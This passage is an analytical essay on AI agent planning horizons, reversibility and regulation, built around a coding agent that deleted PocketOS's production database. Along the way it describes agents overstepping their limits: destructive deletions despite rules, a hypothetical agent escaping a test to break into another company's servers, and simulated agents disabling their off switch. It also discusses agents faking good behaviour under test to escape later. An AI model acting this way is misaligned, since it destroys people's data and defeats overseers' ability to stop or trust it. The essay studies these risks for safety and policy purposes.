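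Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had made a similar mistake with the same command, apparently without an agent. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes while trying to fix a conflict between them. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The customer would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion if they had made it on Railway's website.

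The consequence horizon of deleting a volume therefore depended on where the command came from and which copies existed elsewhere. A more far-sighted agent might not have deleted anything, but once it had sent the command, foresight could not have shortened the loss. Crane told Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have given PocketOS plenty of time. If PocketOS had copied its database to a separate site every night, Crane could have restored all but the last day's records himself.

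### What a short objective leaves out

Suppose an action saves 2 units today but loses 1 unit a day for 90 days, starting today. An agent that counts only the first day scores it at 2 − 1 = +1 and goes ahead. Over all 90 days, the action scores 2 − 90 = −88.

The poisoned well in the earlier factory example did its damage only after the agent's horizon had ended. Here the harm begins at once, and the objective includes the harm but not how long it lasts. The agent therefore gives the deletion a score of +1, the same as an action whose harm ends that evening. Testers would miss this omission if they checked only whether the agent took account of the harm.

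Designers could triple the penalty for each day of harm. The agent would then score the action at −1 and refuse it, but it would also refuse the one-day version, which is worth doing. A longer horizon works better, because an agent that counts at least three days of harm refuses the 90-day version and accepts the one-day version.

With discounting, the agent refuses the 90-day action if γ is above about 0.5, but it can still give almost no weight to how long the harm lasts. At γ = 0.9, it counts 30 days of harm as 9.6 units and 90 days as 10, so it would refuse to cause either for a saving of 2. But if it had already caused the harm, it would give up less than half a unit to end it after 30 days instead of 90, although ending it sooner would spare other people 60 units.

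Another solution is to penalize the agent for the whole loss when it acts. An agent that counts only one day of rewards will still score the action correctly if the full penalty of 90 falls on that day. Someone then has to estimate how long the harm will last, much as the overseer in approval-based training has to estimate later benefits.

The boundaries of a task can also exclude people the agent harms. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills in an exercise that lasts one afternoon, and scores the agent only on the problems it solves. If the agent escapes the test environment and breaks into another company's servers to look for the answers, the exercise still ends that day. The other company may spend weeks finding out what the agent read or changed, and none of that work affects the agent's score.

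### Delaying the deletion

Railway's main response was to make API deletions work as they do on its website. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that anyone who deletes a volume through the API now has 48 hours to undo the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delays deleting the backups. These changes shorten the consequence horizon of a mistake but do not make the agent more careful.

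The 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. A company that opens its payroll archive once a month may not notice that it is gone until the delay has ended. In *Need to recover Postgres* (2026), a customer asked for help recovering a database they had deleted on 3 April, and Railway replied automatically that the 48 hours had passed.

It also covers only the operations that someone has thought to delay. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026, *Production Data Loss*) wrote to the same forum after accidentally replacing a volume. The customer was told that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if they had wiped it instead. Railway's documentation page *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that can't permanently delete a volume in one step might therefore still be able to wipe it.

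An agent with enough access could also remove the protection first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises companies to look for any login an agent can use to delete both the data and its backups, or to shorten how long the company keeps them. Companies should split up those powers before they work on the agent's instructions. They should then confirm that the agent's ordinary login is refused, that a more privileged login can do the job, and that similar destructive actions stay blocked.

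### Asking a person first

The simplest way to require confirmation is to instruct the agent to ask for it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes an instruction to ask before deleting files, dropping database tables or changing shared systems. The instruction also covers the situation Crane describes: "When encountering an obstacle, do NOT use destructive actions as a shortcut."

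Agents don't reliably follow such instructions. Crane says his agent had rules against destructive actions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She blamed its summary of their conversation history, which had left out her instruction to wait for approval. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain computer systems, found that agents sometimes deleted live data from the system they were repairing. In one case, an agent wiped a database server to make it rejoin the others after a network fault. The reviewers flagged only three destructive file operations in 515 logged trials, but they may have missed others.

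Crane therefore wants the hosting company to demand a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. The company then has to decide which actions need one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose sorting them into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
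| R1, restorable | The agent's user can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

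On this scale, the PocketOS deletion looked like R4 on Friday but turned out to be R3, because Railway's staff could restore the data when neither the agent nor Crane could. Publishing private information is always R4, because deleting the message afterwards doesn't make readers forget what they read.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the runs where an attacker had successfully manipulated the agent. Their system would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule of asking for approval before any change would have paused 18. Their system would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a request for a web page as a possible way to leak data. But in 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more often than the simpler rule. Of the 770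 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without any approval request. People who are asked for approval this often may stop reading the requests.

The labels are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were stricter. Waghmare and Sufi present the disagreement as a sign that the definitions need work, not as a measure of accuracy.

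*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task as a whole a *reversibility ratio* from 0 to 1, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts. The PocketOS deletion exposes a weakness in this ratio. A routine job in a test environment would presumably have had a reassuring ratio, but the agent then found a token that gave it a destructive tool the ratio would not have included.

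### When undoing does damage

Other researchers have tried to build agent systems that can undo their own actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes several. SagaLLM, from 2025, plans a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS logs its agents' actions and uses a separate agent to reverse them.

Reversing an action can destroy work that people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and someone else edit a different paragraph, then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to decide. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also removed a row someone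 had added later.

PocketOS faced the same problem on a larger scale. Its customers had been working from the old backup since the weekend, so copying Friday's database over it without merging the two would have erased any new bookings. The longer a company keeps working after a mistake, the harder the mistake is to undo cleanly, even with a perfect backup.

### Penalising lost options

The remaining approach changes what the agent aims for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it makes states of the world harder to reach. They first define how reachable state y is from state x:

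R(x; y) = the maximum, over policies, of E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. With γᵣ = 1, called *undiscounted* reachability, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. If S is the set of all states, s_t the current state and s′_t the baseline state, the penalty is

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states s in S, of max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

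This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Gains in reachability don't offset losses.

The reservoir has two states, full and empty. Suppose the controller has just drained it, and in the baseline it would have kept it full. From the baseline, the controller could have reached either state, so each has a reachability of 1. If the reservoir never refills, the controller can now reach only the empty state, and the penalty is the average loss of reachability, (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. If it refills, the controller can still reach both states, and the penalty is 0.

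At each step the agent receives r − βd, where β sets how much the penalty matters. Without the penalty, a controller that counts only the current step drains the reservoir, because draining earns 3 and holding earns 1. With the penalty, draining permanently is worth 3 − β/2, so the controller holds if β is above 4. Its reward horizon is still one step, but the penalty lowers its immediate reward for permanently losing an option.

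Undiscounted reachability doesn't account for how long a temporary loss lasts, so a database that takes 90 days to restore carries no more penalty than one that takes three, which is none. Discounting adds a penalty that grows with the delay. With γᵣ = 0.99 per day, a state loses 0.03 of its reachability if the agent needs three days to get back to it, and about 0.60 if the agent needs 90.

The penalty depends heavily on the baseline. If the reservoir's valve opens by itself unless the controller holds it shut, doing nothing also empties the reservoir, so the controller can drain it without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the driver did nothing, so with inaction as the baseline, an agent driving it gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

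They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, an agent rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. This happened with discounted reachability but not with the undiscounted version, which doesn't penalise a reversible rescue.

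The paper's preferred baseline, *stepwise inaction*, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The method simulates the futures with and without that action, so the agent is still penalized for putting a vase on a belt if the vase breaks two steps later. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both problems. It also led an agent to push a box to a spot where the box could still be moved, rather than into a corner. A simpler penalty failed this test because it treated every irreversible change as equally bad.

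Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether an agent would disable its own off switch, but they had results only for the two simpler baselines. When the baseline was doing nothing from the start, the agent with the penalty defined above disabled the switch. An agent penalised for gains in reachability as well as losses did not, but such a penalty can also discourage useful changes.

The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Unless someone supplies weights, it also treats all states as equally important, so the penalty for losing three months of bookings may be no larger than the penalty for losing some temporary files. The calculation also relies on the agent's model of the world. An agent that wrongly believed a volume held only test data would calculate too small a penalty and could delete the volume, whereas a 48-hour delay doesn't depend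 on what the agent believes.

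## Proposals to regulate AI agents by how far ahead they plan

Backups, delays and confirmation prompts limit the damage a running agent can do. Some researchers want governments to act earlier and decide which agents developers may build. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) single out what they call *long-term planning agents*. Michael Cohen, the lead author, also led the work on BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room. His co-authors are Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell.

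### What makes an agent a long-term planner

Cohen discussed the definition of a long-term planning agent in September 2024 with Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans. It prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to do more for some goal over a long time horizon.

Despite the name, this is mostly a definition by reward horizon, because the long period is the one over which the goal counts. "Produce plans" refers to search but sets no minimum depth, and "expects" only requires the agent to have some estimate of how things will turn out. Either a deep search or a short search with a good terminal value could supply that estimate. Holtman's one-day agent therefore does not meet the definition, but would if an engineer added an accurate terminal value covering the following years. The definition does not refer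 to the consequence horizon, so an agent can meet it before doing anything.

Taken literally, the word "designed" exempts the kind of model Carlsmith worried might emerge, one trained on short tasks that ends up with longer-term goals than its developers intended. Nobody designed such a model to prefer plans whose benefits come ten years later, but it would be just as dangerous as one designed that way.

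Cohen's central example is a reinforcement learning agent trained to be good at long-term goals. He was less sure about the chatbots of 2024, which he called an "unholy hybrid". They were technically reinforcement learners, but most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which brings their models closer to the definition if the tasks they reward are long.

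### Why single out these agents

Cohen's first reason is the power-seeking argument, applied to an agent that has already seized control of its own reward. Such an agent gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can do better only by lowering the chance that someone interrupts it. Cohen told Kraus that this chance never falls to zero and that the agent can always reduce it by using more energy.

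The longer an agent's horizon, the more it gains by avoiding being stopped. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until someone stops it, and the chance of that is 0.1% at each step. If its objective has no end, it expects about 1,000 more steps of reward, and halving the risk adds another 1,000. If it counts only the next ten steps, halving the risk gains it about 0.03, which would hardly be worth the effort.

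The second reason is that nobody can safely test whether a very capable agent would escape. An agent given a real opportunity might take it. Fake opportunities stop working as tests once the agent recognises them, because it then has a reason to behave well until its developers deploy it. Cohen expects that such tests could produce years of good results and hundreds of papers that would be irrelevant to the first agent able to recognise them.

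This argument also depends on a long reward horizon, since an agent that cared about nothing after the test would have no reason to behave well in order to escape later. It might still behave well because good behaviour earned reward during the test, and then behave differently when deployed. A short reward horizon therefore removes one reason to fake good behaviour, but it doesn't make tests trustworthy in general.

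Cohen says that "magnificent" long-term planners exist in theory, but that nobody knows how to build them or tell them apart from dangerous ones.

### The ban and its proxies

The core proposal in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, is to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. The summary also says governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that regulators can learn about such a system before anyone finishes it. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make these agents safe.

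A regulator would have to decide what "sufficiently capable" means without running the dangerous test. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the resources and kind of training that could produce them. The simplest measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which he calls crude. When he suggested a threshold to Kraus, he gave only a rough range for the exponent, between the twenties and the thirties. Systems that purely imitate humans would be exempt, because he thinks even a very capable imitator would only do what a person might have done.

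Training compute is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. But two models with identical compute could have been trained very differently, one rewarded for each step on its own and the other for results a year later. A regulator can use the compute threshold to decide which systems are large enough to examine, but still has to examine the objective each was trained on.

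### Osogami's limit on autonomous actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) agrees that nobody should develop dangerous long-term planners but doubts that training compute will identify them. Much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation it does while working on a task. This computation is also hard to measure, because agents can store results, share them and reuse them later.

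One of his examples is also a problem for any rule about planning horizons. An agent searches through many possible sequences of steps and finds a good one. Its developers then fine-tune its language model to produce the whole sequence at once. An inspector looking for deep search will no longer find any, although the agent behaves as before.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead regulate what agents do. The first version of Osogami's paper proposed to regulate agents by the sequence of actions they take autonomously. The second version describes the rule as a limit on the extent of autonomous operation, but still measures that extent by the action sequence. It also adds a procedure for regulators, in which a developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the number it may take before a person has to intervene, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

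In its simplest form, the rule lets an agent take T actions in a row before it has to consult a person, provided there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The limit rises one action at a time as evidence builds up, and Osogami intends this to slow the growth of autonomy.

His main argument is that actions are easier to observe than effects. Designers choose an agent's possible actions, and the agent can record each one it takes. A regulator needs to know the state of the world to judge effects. Penalties such as relative reachability work in small simulated worlds where every state is visible. But nobody can write down the state of the internet, or say which features would warn of a global catastrophe.

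An action's effect depends on the state in which the agent takes it, so Osogami requires a sequence of actions to be acceptable from any starting state that people would normally encounter. He suggests that this may not be too strict, because in an *ergodic* environment the starting state eventually stops mattering, but he concedes that real environments are rarely ergodic.

That concession matters more than the paper suggests, because an ergodic environment excludes irreversible harm. The reservoir that refills with probability one half at each step is ergodic, so every effect of draining it fades. The reservoir that never refills is not ergodic, and if the controller holds from now on, it will have water in a century if and only if it has water today. The starting state can therefore matter most for the catastrophes that the rule is meant to prevent.

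The evidence is also hard to collect. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million different sequences of five and 64 million of six, so regulators could test only a sample. And if stealing encryption keys takes exactly six actions, even testing every sequence of five would not reveal the danger. Osogami presents the rule as a baseline for further research and doesn't claim it solves the problem.

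### Why sequence length is not a horizon

The number of actions an agent takes is different from all three horizons. A controller that holds the water for 1,000 steps takes 1,000 actions, but if holding is the baseline, those actions have no consequence horizon. Draining the reservoir that never refills takes one action, and its effect is permanent. A planner that studies the next fifty years and then sends a single recommendation also takes one action, but its planning and reward horizons are very long.

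A long sequence of actions doesn't require deep search, since an agent could take a thousand actions without ever looking beyond the next one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of language-model agents, gives some evidence of this. It compares agents that chose each step by its immediate score with agents that first looked ahead, using two sets of questions that take several steps to answer. As the questions required longer planning, accuracy fell quickly for the step-by-step agents and more slowly for those that looked ahead. The step-by-step agents often picked a step that scored well at once but led nowhere, even in a setting where all the information needed to plan was available.

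Osogami accepts that length is "not a direct proxy for risk", but argues that an agent allowed more actions can bring about more outcomes, so the number of dangerous sequences grows. This is right for a fixed set of actions, but the number of actions depends on what developers count as one. They could count every token, or only requests to outside systems. Osogami favours counting actions with tangible effects, but a single request to an outside system could run a script with 10,000 commands.

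Several agents can also share a job while each stays under its own limit. Osogami would count all their actions together as a graph, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

He suggests enforcing the limit by building it into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes within T actions or shuts down. This would not necessarily shorten its reward horizon. An agent limited to ten actions could still aim for the best possible result in ten years' time. It would then have strong reason to choose actions with lasting effects, such as setting up a program that keeps running after the agent stops.

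### Planning and irreversibility in current rules

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is for developers of the most advanced models, already lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. It lists operating autonomously as a separate item. Bengio, who co-wrote the *Science* article, chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter.

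The listing has a much weaker effect than a ban. Developers who sign the Code must consider such capabilities when they assess a model, and report to the EU's AI Office on how they have dealt with the risks. The Code sets no maximum planning horizon. It is also optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to that overview, the European Commission begins enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

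A different EU rule depends on whether harm is irreversible. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a model that has led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The rule concerns the consequence horizon and applies however far ahead the model planned.

Two days may be too short to know whether a disruption is irreversible. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday and announced its recovery on the Monday. If the company had been running a power grid, the deadline could have passed while the loss still looked permanent. Reporting at once and correcting the report later would make sense, but then the deadline would depend on how bad the disruption looks, which may be quite different from how long it lasts.

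Other rules depend on the size of an effect. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, targeted AI systems that caused mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage. Cohen told Kraus that the bill wasn't really about loss of control. A week-long outage could have exceeded its damage threshold, even though a permanent loss worth a million dollars would have fallen far below it.

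Policy proposals from 2026 mix these ideas. At a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants wanted governments to define advanced AI by what it can do, including whether it can "operate autonomously over long horizons". "Horizon" there seems to mean how long a system can work unattended, which is closer to Osogami's measure than to planning. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, chose its 23 proposals on automated AI research partly because they address serious and irreversible harms. The institute used irreversibility to choose policies, not as a test for a court to apply to an agent.

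Medicine may need a more direct test than how far ahead an agent plans. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes to govern medical agents by recoverability, because small decisions can add up over a patient's treatment. It also cites an evaluation in which the best agent succeeded on 46 of 100 long tasks with electronic health records. An agent may draw up a good plan for several months of treatment and still fail to carry it out.

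### Three systems under four rules

The differences are clear in three systems. The first is a capable long-term planner that acts only inside a simulation. The second is an agent trained one step at a time with approval from a far-sighted overseer, as in MONA. The third is a coding agent that can delete live data, like the one at PocketOS.

| Rule | Planner in a simulation | One-step agent with approval | Coding agent with live data |
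|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on capable long-term planners | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if trained for long-term goals |
| Osogami's limit | Covered only when it acts outside | Covered | Length limit fails, but the list of actions may help |
| EU Code | Covered if built on a leading general-purpose model | Same | Same, for the model's developer |
| EU report on irreversible disruption | Nothing to report | Only after the harm | Only after permanent harm to critical infrastructure |

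The ban covers the simulated planner even though the planner has had no effect on the outside world. Cohen's reasons for the ban still apply if the planner is very capable, because it might find a way out of the simulation or persuade people to act on its results. Otherwise, the ban looks excessive for a program that plans imaginary cities. If Osogami's limit counts only outside actions, the planner could prepare for years inside the simulation and then send one message, and only the message would count towards the limit.

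MONA is the hardest case for the definition. Its training objective does not reward the agent for choosing plans because of their long-term results, so the agent seems to be exempt. But if the overseer's approval is perfect, the agent acts exactly as the best long-term planner would. If the overseer is also an AI system, the two together are arguably an algorithm designed to prefer plans with good long-term results. A legislator would have to specify whether the rule applies to the agent alone or to the agent and overseer together.

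There is a good reason to exempt agents trained with MONA, which separates acting from looking ahead and so removes some of the incentives that worry Cohen. A law that treated these agents like ordinary long-term planners would discourage developers from using MONA. Osogami's limit would have this effect, since it gives a MONA agent no more freedom than any other agent with the same actions and safety record. The EU Code would still require an assessment, because one-step training doesn't keep a model from learning to plan.

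The coding agent needed only one command, so no limit on the number of actions would have stopped it. Osogami's list of permitted actions is more useful, and a developer should exclude from it anything harmful in itself. He adds that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check. Many coding agents that can run any command would fail this test. But PocketOS's founder didn't know that his token could delete a database, so he might have left deletion off his list without removing the agent's ability to do it.

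The EU Code places its duties on the model's developer, but other companies were responsible for the decisive faults at PocketOS, which were a token with excessive permissions and a missing confirmation step. The reporting rule would not have applied either, since car rental bookings are not critical infrastructure and the data was recovered.

### The case for a narrow rule

Cohen and his co-authors could reasonably reply that their proposal is meant to stop agents from permanently taking control, not to protect databases. Companies can study database deletions, insure against them and add a 48-hour delay after the first few, but nobody could add a delay after an agent had permanently taken control. A law against one extreme danger can leave ordinary accidents to other laws.

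A rule based on consequences also has a serious timing problem. Regulators can measure an effect only after it has happened, and they can predict it only with a good model of the world. An objective, by contrast, exists before deployment, so an inspector can read the reward function, the episode length and the discount factor, and ask what they reward. Cohen made a similar point to Kraus when he said that people can reason carefully about an agent's incentives if they know the criterion it uses to pick actions.

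However, those settings can make a system look more short-sighted than it is, as with YouTube's recommender and some of the Q-learning agents. The inspector would also need to establish which later events can affect the training signal. That takes more work than reading a number in a file, but it is probably easier than predicting everything a capable agent might do.

The definition also has no numerical threshold for "long", and regulators would have to keep shortening any limit they chose as agents found faster ways to gain control. Cohen admits that a ban would stop some harmless systems, and he doubts that anyone can yet define precisely which systems are dangerous.

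Some researchers no longer use the planning horizon as the main dividing line. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, attribute the danger to generalist agents that plan, act and pursue goals across nearly everything people can do. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and controlling a system's agency directly, as separate from its intelligence. Under either approach, a regulator could restrict a fast agent with short-term goals that the 2024 definition leaves out, but would first need an agreed way to measure agency.
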